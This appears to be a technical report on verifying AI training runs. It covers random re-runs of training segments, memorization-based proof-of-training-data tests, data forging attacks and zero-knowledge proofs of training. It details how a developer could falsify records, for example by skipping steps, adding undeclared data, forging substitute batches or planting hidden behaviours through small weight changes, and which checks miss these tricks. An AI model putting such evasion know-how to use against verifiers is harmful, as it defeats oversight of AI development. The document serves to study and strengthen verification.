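1. The scientist experiments freely, then posts a "blueprint" that fixes the data, architecture, settings and procedure for one training run.
2. During that run, the scientist records statistics about the gradients, the weights and the loss for every batch.
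3. The scientist commits to each epoch's checkpoints on the public ledger before a random draw selects the segments to check.
4. The verifier trains a separate model from the same blueprint and uses it to learn what honest statistics look like and how much honest re-runs differ.
5. The verifier compares the scientist's statistics with these and repeats the selected segments.

For each repeated segment, the verifier calculates the error

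$e = \dfrac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert}$

where $w$ is the checkpoint at the start, $w'$ is the scientist's checkpoint at the end, and $\hat{w}$ is the verifier's own result. The error is therefore the distance between the two results as a fraction of how far the weights moved in the re-run. Usually, the verifier sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error in honest segments of its own run.

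The *SciCheck* experiments used three small networks, one that classified particle-physics data, one that told cats from dogs, and one that reconstructed handwritten digits. The main test covered 1,620 training runs. The scientist trained honestly in some runs, used altered gradients or corrupted data in others, and skipped part of the training in the rest. The verifier repeated 10 segments of 50 steps from each run.

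The system rejected every run with altered gradients or corrupted data. It also rejected 4.4% of the honest runs of the cat-and-dog network, but none of the honest runs of the other two. The incomplete runs were harder to catch:

| Share of the training never carried out | Runs that should pass at most, by the formula | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

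The results are close to the formula for random checks, which is good evidence that the formula works in practice when re-runs reliably reveal false segments. The cat-and-dog network had the highest pass rate, with 21 of 45 incomplete runs (47%) passing. In at least 20 of those 21, the random selection missed every false segment.

The tolerance also let an incomplete segment pass. The chips did not repeat the cat-and-dog network's calculations exactly, so the tolerance for that network ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. The scientist had carried out only 35 of the segment's 50 steps, but the error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65.

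Re-runs alone were about as accurate as the full system, whereas no statistical method could reliably tell incomplete runs from honest ones. The scientist supplies the statistics and can report convincing figures for training that never took place. Relying on loss curves or other summaries from a developer carries the same risk.

Re-running the 10 segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trained a model of its own. That would be impractical for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a verifier would have to set the tolerance without the statistical test. Posting a root for each epoch reduced the scientist's storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

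*SciCheck* also has a flaw in how it announces its selections. If the verifier always checks a fixed number of segments and reveals them epoch by epoch, the scientist will know when the last one has been revealed and that the rest of the run will go unchecked. A better rule is to give every segment the same independent chance of selection. In the running example, each of the 1,000 segments could have a 2% chance. The verifier would still repeat about 20 on average, with an 87% chance of catching a record that is false in a tenth of its segments, and the scientist could not use earlier selections to predict later ones.

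The protocol doesn't yet require the segments to form one continuous run. A verifier should check that each segment ends with the weights the next one starts with, and that the last segment ends with the model the regulator evaluated. This only requires comparing hashes, so the developer of the declared model could do it for all 1,000 segments with almost no computation.

The largest network in the experiments had about 500,000 parameters, and the declared model is 140,000 times larger. The experiments did not include the ledger, and nobody tried to design a false record that would pass a re-run. The results therefore support the arithmetic of random checks, but they don't show how much a developer with the true transcript would have to spend to produce a false one that passes, a question Shavit raised in 2023.

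## Testing which data was used

Re-running 20 of the declared run's 1,000 segments leaves the other 980 unchecked. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests that need little enough compute to apply to every segment. They concentrated on showing which data produced the weights, which operation counts can't show, and they call a protocol that does this a proof-of-training-data.

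The verifier must accept an honest record with high probability. It must also reject, with high probability, any false dataset that the developer could feasibly come up with, even if the developer spends more on the deception than on the original training. This is slightly less demanding than Shavit's proof-of-training-transcript, because the verifier doesn't have to confirm the training settings as well. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

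- Uniqueness: the developer can't find a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights under the agreed training rules.
- Faithfulness: if the checkpoints could not have come from training on the declared data, the verifier can detect this.

Uniqueness would fail if a developer could replace the hazardous text in its record with harmless text that leads to the same weights. Faithfulness would fail if the developer could invent checkpoints, or leave some of the training text out of the record, without the verifier noticing. Choi and colleagues aim to detect datasets in which a substantial fraction of the items are false, and they concede that a test that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a dataset with only a few false items.

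### A seed computed from the dataset

Training software uses a random seed to generate the starting weights and to shuffle the data. If the developer can choose the seed freely, it can look for a convenient starting point or order. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the seed from the data:

$\text{seed} = H(h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_n, x)$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the hashes of the training items, and the commas mean joining the values end to end. The developer chooses $x$, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. One public procedure turns the seed into starting weights, and another turns it into an order for the data. The developer keeps the last items in that order out of training, and the verifier uses them for comparison. A verifier who has only the hashes of the items can recompute the seed.

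The declared run has 1.8 billion sequences of text. Suppose that after training, the developer replaces one hazardous sequence in its record with a harmless one. This changes the sequence's hash and therefore the seed. The new seed gives different starting weights and a new order for all the sequences. Each sequence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in the same segment as before, so the record no longer fits the checkpoints. Trying other values of $x$ would not help much, because $x$ allows only about 4.3 billion orders, a negligible share of all the ways to arrange 1.8 billion sequences.

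The seed also makes it harder to craft data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. The developer would need to know the weights when the model processes that data, but the weights depend on the seed, which depends on all the data. The developer would therefore have to finish the dataset before knowing what to put in it.

This is a strong argument but not a proof. Choi and colleagues know of no way to craft data that would work whatever the model's weights were, but they don't prove that none exists. Their argument that the developer can't search for a convenient set of starting weights is also informal. It fails for the simplest models, which end up with nearly the same weights whatever weights they start with.

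### The memorization test

The seed determines which text the model should have processed in each segment. To check that it did, the verifier can use the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this with a memorization score:

$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$

where $d$ is a training item and $W$ is a checkpoint. The score is near zero, on average, for text the model has not yet trained on, and positive for text it has just trained on. Subtracting the loss on $d$ from the loss on held-out text removes the general improvement that comes with more training.

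The table shows how the score might change for text from segment 500. The losses are invented.

| Checkpoint | Loss on held-out text | Loss on text from segment 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After segment 499 | 2.010 | 2.010 | 0.000 |
| After segment 500 | 2.009 | 1.994 | 0.015 |
| After segment 501 | 2.008 | 1.999 | 0.009 |
| After segment 502 | 2.007 | 2.001 | 0.006 |

The score peaks right after the model trains on the text, then falls as the model partly forgets it. If the chips had trained on something else during segment 500, there would be no peak.

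Scores for single items vary a lot because some texts are easier to predict than others. The verifier therefore samples many items and looks at how much each one's score changes from one checkpoint to the next. To test the data order, it counts how many of a segment's items have a larger jump than the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order is wrong, about half of the items should have a larger jump. If 550 of 1,000 do, the probability of finding at least that many with the wrong order is less than 0.1%.

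Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. The average score for each segment's text peaked at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on that segment. The pattern disappeared when they scored the checkpoints against a different random order of the training data. They found the same peaks in published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

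Sampling 1% of the data was usually enough, and sometimes 0.1% was. At 1%, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The verifier calculates four sets of losses, each on 1% of the data, and calculating a loss takes a third of the computing of a training step. For the declared run, the tests would take $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or about 14 hours on all 4,096 chips. They would cover all 1,000 segments, unlike 20 re-runs, which would take slightly more computing.

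The peaks were clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for a model with 70 billion parameters. They weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. By then they were hard to see in the smallest Pythia model but still clear in the one with a billion parameters. A verifier should therefore probably re-run more of the last segments.

### Estimating how much data the developer skipped

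A developer might train on only part of a segment's declared text, to save money or to make room for something else. The skipped items would behave like held-out text, so the verifier can estimate an upper limit on how many there are:

$\lambda = \dfrac{\text{share of declared items with unusually small jumps}}{\text{share of held-out items with unusually small jumps}}$

Suppose "unusually small" means the lowest 10% of jumps among held-out items. If the developer skipped half of the declared items, about a tenth of the skipped ones would fall in this range. That is 5% of all declared items, so $\lambda$ would be at least 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the developer skipped at most about 5% of the declared items. A high $\lambda$ gives the verifier a reason to re-run the segment, but it doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything.

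Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 while skipping none, 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data in a segment. The estimate separated the honest segments from all the others, even those missing only 5%. It also gave a tight limit for honest training of the two larger Pythia models, but not of the smallest. The limit for the billion-parameter model was still about 5% when checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. The declared run's segments are 3,840 steps long, which is within the tested range, but its model is 70 times larger than the billion-parameter model.

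### What the tests detected and missed

In the full protocol, the verifier recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights. For every segment, it applies the low-compute tests and measures how far the weights moved. It then re-runs the suspicious segments and a few random ones. The table shows how the protocol performs against different false records. "Expected" marks results that Choi and colleagues inferred but did not test.

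| False record | Memorization test | Movement of the weights | Re-running the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins two separate training runs | Detects it | Large jump at the join | Expected to detect it |
| Contains checkpoints made by averaging two real ones | Detects it | Can look normal | Expected to detect it |
| Lists data that the developer skipped | Detects it, except in the smallest model | Not a reliable sign | Expected to detect it |
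| Leaves out a lot of extra data in one segment | Misses it | Usually a spike | Detects it |
| Leaves out extra data in every segment | Misses it | No single segment stands out | Expected to detect it in random segments |
| Leaves out a little extra data in a few segments | Misses it | Probably misses it | Detects it only if the verifier picks the right segment |

Undeclared extra data is the most serious gap because the verifier can't calculate a score for text it doesn't know about, and the declared text still produces normal peaks. When Choi and colleagues added 5% program code to one segment of GPT-2's training, the memorization test showed no difference. But the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, and re-running the segment gave a clearly different result.

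In the running case, a developer could train on 150 billion undeclared tokens by replacing the declared text in ten segments. The peaks would then be missing from all ten, and the memorization test should reveal the replacement, whereas 20 random re-runs would have only an 18% chance of reaching at least one of them. If the developer instead added 1% to the declared text in ten segments, it could train on 1.5 billion undeclared tokens. That percentage is smaller than any addition in the experiments, and the verifier might not notice it.

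The protocol also misses small direct changes to the weights, which could give the model a hidden behaviour. A developer might disguise larger changes by misreporting the learning rate, or combine several methods of cheating. Choi and colleagues did not test these combinations and describe their tools as a first proposal for others to attack and improve.

### Later evidence from larger models

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found related memory effects in models with up to 12 billion parameters. The paper tests whether one person's model came from another person's training run by measuring how well the model predicts each training text and checking whether it does better on texts used later in the run. If the original developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should show no such trend.

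The test was applied to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of seeing such a strong trend by chance was around one in 100 million or less. This is good evidence that traces of the data order persist at scale and after fine-tuning. A regulator that could only send queries to a model could use the test to check that the model descended from the declared run. But the test wouldn't reveal what data the developer used for fine-tuning, and a record that was false in a few segments could still show the overall trend.

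*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced those models, found that training order had little effect on memorization, with memorized passages coming about equally from all parts of the run. This seems to contradict the tests above, but *Pythia* counted only passages that a model could continue word for word, while those tests average tiny differences in loss over many texts. A verifier therefore has to measure losses and can't rely on asking the model to recite its training data.

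The model's internal activity may also show the order in which it was trained on different data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on six datasets in turn. When they averaged its internal activity over each dataset, the averages fell along a line, with the most recent data at one end and data the model had never seen at the other. From the fourth stage on, the first dataset looked the same as unseen data, so this method would work only for fairly recent training.

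### Reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol because the developer can't hash answers that the model hasn't generated yet. They allow for data that arrives in large batches, with a new seed for each batch. Each batch must be large enough that the developer can't try every possible order. This could cover a developer that collects a large set of answers before training on them, but not one that generates new answers at every step. This gap has become more important since 2023 as reasoning models have spread.

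A recent experiment suggests that tests designed for ordinary training may not work for reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit of answering one nonsense word with another in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, strengthened it with reinforcement learning, and tried several standard methods for tracing it to the generated answers that had taught it. In two of three runs, ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients worked as well as the best of these methods. Attempts to identify individual answers gave different results from one run to the next. These results show that a verifier shouldn't trust a method for reinforcement learning because of a single successful run. They don't show that verification is impossible, since Nautiyal was trying to explain a behaviour rather than check a developer's record.

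### Whether a record can identify its data

Researchers disagree about whether a training record can ever show which data the developer used. The dispute began with privacy law, which can require a company to remove a person's data from a model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, pointed out that a company might leave the model unchanged and rewrite its record instead. This is possible because different batches can have the same average gradient. For example, gradients of 1 and 5 for some weight average 3, and so do gradients of 2 and 4. A real model has many weights, so the averages must approximately match for all of them. Thudi and colleagues found close enough matches for standard models and concluded that a record can't formally prove that certain data weren't used.

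In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) extended this to two collections of small pictures. They produced an alternative record that left the picture out for at least 98.8% of the pictures in one and 87.8% in the other. The method did not work for unusual pictures that had no close substitutes.

Later papers questioned whether such records would deceive a careful verifier. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which only one set of data could have produced a particular training step. A verifier can check these conditions on real checkpoints, and all the checkpoints sampled in the experiments met them.

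Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors from substituted data with those from honest re-runs. In two number formats, replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest error. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large training runs, they were about 100 times larger. But when only one item in a batch of 100 differed, the bfloat16 errors were sometimes no larger than the honest ones. The declared run has about 480 sequences in each batch, so replacing one sequence might be even harder to detect.

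Their models had at most 5.7 million parameters, so the exact ratios may not apply to the declared run. They also warn that the tolerance is hard to set. In one test, repeating a step on the same type of chip gave no error, but repeating it on a different type gave an error of about $10^{-6}$. A verifier that set the tolerance using only its own chips could therefore reject an honest record. Using H100s for the re-runs would reduce this risk.

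Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved that suitable substitutes are extremely rare. Under certain assumptions, the share of possible data that would work shrinks at least as fast as

$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, $d$ is the number of values that describe an item, and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 100, halving the tolerance shrinks this limit by a factor of about $10^{15}$. Of course, a developer would search for substitutes deliberately instead of picking data at random. Dixit and colleagues reply that the resulting data would look unnatural, so statistical tests could find it. Their proof treats data as continuous numbers and replaces items within individual steps, so it doesn't directly settle the question for text or for a complete training record.

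Thudi and colleagues are right that an approximate match can't formally exclude every other dataset. This is a serious problem for someone who wants proof that a company deleted a single photograph. It matters less to a regulator looking for large amounts of hazardous text, because the developer would have to replace much of the data in many batches, and substitution worked worst in that case. The seed rule makes substitution harder still, because replacing any data after training changes the whole data order.

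*zkUnlearner* (2025) also proposes publicly verifiable randomness for choosing each batch, but points out that this can't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the removed item, because the near-copy produces almost the same update. This is a minor problem for a rule about subject matter, because a near-copy of a forbidden text would usually be forbidden too.

### Showing that no other data was used

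A verifier can more easily confirm that a model trained on a particular text than that it trained on nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023), for example, proposes a public trust that would license training data to AI companies. The trust could plant secret pairs of questions and answers in its data, then check whether the finished model gave those answers. However, a company could also train on its own data and still pass this check.

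For the running case, the verifier has to exclude undeclared data at three points:

- Before the first step, the developer might start from a model it has already trained. Starting weights computed from the seed rule this out.
- During the run, it might add text to the declared batches. The verifier has to rely on the movement of the weights and on re-runs, which can miss small additions.
- After the last step, it might fine-tune the model on something else. The verifier can compare the hash of the last checkpoint with the model that the regulator evaluates, but the developer could still use a different version elsewhere.

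To address the last problem, Chan and colleagues suggest giving the hash to the cloud company that runs the model for users, which would refuse to run anything that doesn't match it. If the developer uses its own chips, the trust could send the public version secret questions and compare its answers with the verified model's. They see no good solution if only the developer has the final weights. They also suggest comparing the model's performance with what scaling laws predict for the declared amount of data. A model that does better than predicted might have trained on more data, but the developer might also have used better methods, so this is weak evidence by itself.

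The proof-of-training-data tests also require access to the weights and at least some of the training text, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on a trusted cluster and letting the verifier keep only hashes outside that cluster. The developer would still have to put its complete model and data on machines it doesn't fully control.

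## Proving a training run cryptographically without re-running it

Re-runs and data tests require the developer to put its weights and training text on a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. The developer would train on its own machines and produce a file that the verifier could check to confirm that every update followed the declared rules, without seeing the weights or text or repeating any of the training.

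*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for such a proof. The verifier must accept a true statement from an honest developer, have only a negligible chance of accepting a false one from a dishonest developer, and learn nothing except that the statement is true. For a long training run, the proof also has to be short and quick to check.

### Turning a training step into equations

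The developer starts by committing to the dataset, the starting weights and the training settings. It then writes each update as equations that link the old weights, the data and the new weights. In a common optimizer, the running averages for each weight follow

$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad\qquad v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are fixed settings. Leaving out some corrections, the weight then moves by $\eta\, m_{t+1}/\sqrt{v_{t+1}}$. The gradients come from the forward and backward passes, which are mostly matrix multiplications and so consist of additions and multiplications too.

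One step of the declared run has about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ of these operations, far too many for a verifier to check one at a time. Most of the systems below use a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about a single value. Suppose the developer claims that the values of

$g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy$

add up to 11 over the four cases where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1.

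1. The developer adds the two cases for $y$ and sends the result, $7x + 2$. The verifier checks that its values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random $x$, say 5, where $7x + 2$ is 37. The developer sends $g(5, y) = 15y + 11$. The verifier checks that the values at $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, which are 11 and 26, add up to 37.
3. The verifier picks a random $y$, say 4, where $15y + 11$ is 71. It then checks that $g(5, 4)$ is 71.

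If the developer had claimed 12, it would have needed a different line in step 1, such as $8x + 2$. Two different lines meet at most at one point, and in practice the verifier picks $x$ at random from about $2^{255}$ numbers. The false line therefore almost certainly gives the wrong value at $x$, and the error carries through to the last check.

Each round of the sumcheck removes one variable and halves the number of cases. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion FLOP, but the sumcheck takes only 13 rounds.

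In a real proof, the last check depends on secret weights, so the developer uses a kind of commitment that lets it prove one value calculated from the weights without revealing the weights. The developer also adds random numbers to its messages so that they don't leak information.

### Why non-linear functions and rounding are costly

Language models also use functions that are not sums of products. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. To prove such a calculation, the developer and verifier agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that each of its secret input-output pairs appears in the table. After combining each pair into one number, it shows that

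$\sum_i \dfrac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \dfrac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}$

where $s_i$ are the secret entries, $t_j$ are the table's entries, $m_j$ is how often the developer used entry $j$, and $\beta$ is a random number from the verifier. If the secret entries are 3, 3 and 7, both sides equal $2/(\beta+3) + 1/(\beta+7)$. An entry that isn't in the table would leave a term on the left with no match on the right.

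*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports proving times for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Softmax took 56–64% of the proving time. Multiplications by the model's weight matrices took only 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59, although matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic when a chip runs the model without producing a proof.

Rounding adds more work because proof systems use whole numbers. With a scale of 1,000, the developer would store 1.234 as 1,234 and 0.567 as 567. Their product is 699,678, which the developer has to divide by 1,000 and round to 700. A chip rounds automatically, but in the proof the developer has to show that the discarded remainder was within the allowed range.

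This arithmetic also differs from the 16-bit arithmetic that chips normally use for training. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) therefore accept an update if each value is within a set tolerance. They say that attempts to exploit the tolerance fail because the proof enforces it at every step. But a limit on each step doesn't by itself prevent small deviations from adding up over millions of steps, a weakness shared by approximate re-runs.

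### Folding the proofs into one

A separate proof for every step would be awkward to store and check. Akgül and colleagues report that the proof for one step is 220 kilobytes and takes 7.6 milliseconds to check. The 3.84 million steps of the declared run would therefore produce 845 gigabytes of proofs, which would take about eight hours to check.

A developer can combine proofs of individual training steps into one proof for the whole run, because checking a proof is itself a computation that can be proved. The developer writes the check as equations and proves that it succeeded. The proof for step 2 can then also show that the proof for step 1 was valid and that step 2 started from the weights step 1 produced. Repeating this for each later step extends the proof to the whole run. The developer can also combine proofs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which lets many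 machines work at once.

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) applies folding to a training method that adds noise to protect people's privacy. The final proof is 3 to 4 kilobytes and takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. Li and Fan (2025) used Merkle trees to fold proofs for recurrent networks, an older type of model that processes a sequence one item at a time.

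In the system Akgül and colleagues describe, the verifier sees hashes of the starting model, the dataset and the finished model, along with the training settings and the permitted rounding errors. The proof hides the training examples, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. It can also hide which examples were in each batch. A developer might still object to revealing its training settings if it considers them a trade secret.

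### Systems that prove training steps

The first practical protocols handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) then presented Kaizen, which proves each training step of a neural network. The researchers tested it on VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 16 images per step. *zkDL* (2023) had already reported much faster proofs for a different network with the same number of parameters. The table compares these systems with the two newer ones for language models.

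| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | Training steps | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step | Not given | Not given |
| Kaizen | Training steps | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes per step | 130 ms | 1.63 MB |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | Fine-tuning steps | Small adapter on a language model of unstated size | 16.8 seconds per step | 181 ms | 4.1 MB |
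| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of a finished model | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds in total | Under 0.5 seconds | 17–20 MiB |

Kaizen's checking time and proof size don't depend on the number of training steps or the size of the dataset. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that it generated proofs 24 times faster than general-purpose folding methods, but *zkDL* shows that proving can take less than 15 minutes for networks of this size.

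Akgül and colleagues reduce the work by proving only the changes to an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. For an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix, a "rank 8" adapter consists of two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers each, and the model adds their product to the original matrix. Training therefore changes about 131,000 numbers instead of 67 million. Proving time rose to 31.2 seconds per step when the rank was doubled to 16, and to 40 seconds when the rank stayed at 8 but the text length doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

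Proofs for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would take about 47 hours, at 16.8 seconds each. Folding them took another 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The approximations increased the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 2 to 3%.

These figures need independent confirmation. Akgül and colleagues don't name the original model or give its size. One pass through their 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take 3,125 steps, but they report results for passes of 10,000 steps. Liao and colleagues report proofs for the same kind of fine-tuning on LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters, which makes the approach more credible but doesn't confirm the timings.

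Proofs of fine-tuning could be useful even if proving the main run remains impractical, because fine-tuning is short and random re-runs can easily miss it. If the developer proved that the released model came from the last committed checkpoint through a declared fine-tuning run, the verifier would not need to sample the fine-tuning run.

### What zkLLMPoT certifies

The name zkLLMPoT includes "proof of training", but the system doesn't prove any training steps. Its certificate covers the result of running a finished model on some text:

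1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the loss, and sets an acceptable range.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test text.
4. The developer runs the model on the text and proves that the committed weights produce the result it reports.

The developer commits to the weights before seeing the text, so it can't adjust them to suit those passages. The proof doesn't cover the backward pass, the optimizer or the training data, so it takes the same amount of computation whether the model was trained for one step or a million. Two models trained on completely different data could both receive a certificate. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

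This may be all a regulator needs to enforce a rule about benchmark performance, and the developer could keep its weights secret. A low loss on text about a subject could also suggest what the model had learned. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which extra training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. But the loss would not identify the documents that caused the improvement, and the developer could still keep a different model from the one it committed to.

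Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately on one A100, using artificial numbers and an input length of 512 tokens, and added up the results rather than timing a complete proof. By the same method, they estimate 131 seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. If each of the 868 biology questions from O'Brien and colleagues' experiment needed its own proof, the proofs for a model of that size would take about 32 hours on one chip.

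Committing to the weights takes longer than a single proof, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to the declared model's weights would take about two and a half hours, but the developer would have to do it only once for each version it wanted to certify.

### The cost compared with re-running

Liang and colleagues give Kaizen's proving time more exactly, as 882 seconds per step. At that rate, a million steps would take about 28 years. The times in the table are this and the other rates multiplied by the number of steps in the declared run, with no adjustment for that run's much larger model.

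| Method | Model behind the rate | Time for 3.84 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, one step at a time | 10 million parameters | 107 years |
| Verifiable fine-tuning, one step at a time | Small adapter | 2 years |
| *zkDL*, one step at a time | 10 million parameters | Up to 44 days |
| Re-running 2% of segments on all 4,096 chips | 70 billion parameters | 21 hours |

The wait could be shorter than the first three rows show, because many machines could prove different steps at once. With 4,096 machines, Kaizen's 107 years would fall to less than ten days. But the declared model has 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-11. If proving time grew in proportion, 4,096 machines would need about 183 years, before allowing for the larger batches. This is a very rough estimate, since the two models have different architectures and newer proof systems may be much faster.

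A simpler way to compare proofs with re-running part of the training doesn't depend on how proving time grows with model size. Re-running 2% of the segments takes, on average, 0.02 seconds of computing for every one-second training step. To use less computing than that, a proof system would have to prove each step in under 0.02 seconds on the same chips. None of these systems comes close, even for much smaller models.

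The extra computation would give a stronger result. A complete proof covers every step, whereas random re-runs can miss a few false segments. The verifier can also check the proof on an ordinary computer, without a trusted cluster.

A developer could reduce the computation by proving only a random sample of steps. Akgül and colleagues simulated this with 200 participants training a model together. Checking 10% of the participants' steps detected planted violations, such as an altered learning rate, more than 99% of the time within two rounds. For the declared run, the developer would need to have committed to the weights before and after each sampled step. The verifier would be as likely to miss a few false steps as with random re-runs.

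### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof applies to the committed data, whatever that data contains. In Akgül and colleagues' scheme, a regulator can limit categories of text, for example by allowing no more than 5% of each pass through the data to be medical. The developer proves, without revealing the documents, that it stayed within the limit. But the proof relies on the category labels attached to the documents, so it is still valid if the developer labels a pathogen manual as general text. Either someone has to check the labels, or the parties have to agree on a filter that assigns them and the developer has to prove that it applied the filter.

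Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a developer that chooses the random seed can bias the model while following every training rule. They propose proving that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one. This works only for convex problems, where any solution that can't be improved by small changes is also the best overall. Training a large neural network isn't a convex problem, so a verifier would need to control the seed instead, for example by computing it from the data.

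Reuel and colleagues list proof of learning and the verification of compute workloads as separate open problems. A proof of training doesn't solve the workload problem, because its equations contain nothing about the hardware. The developer could produce a valid proof for a model trained in another building while the 4,096 H100s did something else.

Akgül and colleagues suggest combining the proof with attestation. In their test, having an enclave attest to the program that selected the training batches added 3 to 6% to the running time. The gradients and intermediate results stayed outside the enclave, so this attestation would not show which AI chips calculated them.

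Even if a proof identified the chips, it would account only for the $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of the declared training run. The verifier would need other evidence to find out whether the same chips had also trained an undeclared model.

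## Judging the identified model and the chip time left unexplained

If the re-runs and data tests convince the verifier that the declared 70-billion-parameter model came from the committed training record, both sides agree on which files contain the model's weights and training data. Most of the rules listed at the start concern those weights or that data. The verifier still has to examine the files without learning the developer's secrets, check that users are getting the same model, and find out what else the 4,096 chips were doing.

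### Testing the files on a trusted cluster

The trusted cluster that repeats training segments can also run these tests. Shavit describes a procedure along these lines:

1. The verifier gives the cluster the hashes it received during the run.
2. The developer loads the weights, the data and the code.
3. The cluster hashes the files and checks that they match.
4. It runs the tests that both sides have agreed on.
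5. It reports only "pass" or "fail". A failure leads to an investigation.

The cluster keeps no files afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and operate the machines, so that the developer can't tamper with the results. People the developer trusts would control the room, watch the operators, search them for storage devices on the way out, and block radio signals with a metal enclosure. Someone could still bribe a guard, but the developer already runs that risk in its own data centre.

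The verifier may not trust the company that made the AI chips, even if the verifier operates the cluster. It could then ask the developer to convert the code for another manufacturer's chips and compare the results.

Testing a finished model takes far less hardware than repeating its training. The 140 gigabytes of weights fit on two H100s, so one ordinary server with eight chips would be enough. A report of a thousand test scores takes up only a few kilobytes, and the developer can read it before it leaves the room.

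A fixed set of tests may miss something that a curious expert would follow up. But if human inspectors design new tests as they go, they learn more about the model, and they can't erase what they learn. Baker and colleagues suggest using an AI system as the inspector and wiping its memory afterwards. In 2025 they were unsure when such systems would be reliable enough.

### Searching the data and the code

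The cluster can search the whole training set for regulated content. Running a one-billion-parameter model over all 15 trillion tokens to flag suspicious passages would take about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 0.5% of the training compute.

Checking a random sample takes much less work. From one million of the 1.8 billion sequences, the verifier could estimate a 1% share of hazardous text to within about 0.02 percentage points, which is precise enough to check a rule about the overall make-up of the data. But if the dataset contained only 1,000 forbidden sequences, the sample would have only a 42% chance of including any of them, so verifying a complete ban requires searching the whole dataset.

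The developer could also disguise the text, for example by writing a DNA sequence as a string of ordinary words. Baker and colleagues list several ways to look for this: the verifier can compare how often each token appears with what is normal for that kind of text, measure how badly an existing model predicts the text, or ask the developer to show where a random sample of the data came from. Honest data can also look strange, especially if another model generated it, so an odd result calls for a closer look but does not by itself establish a violation.

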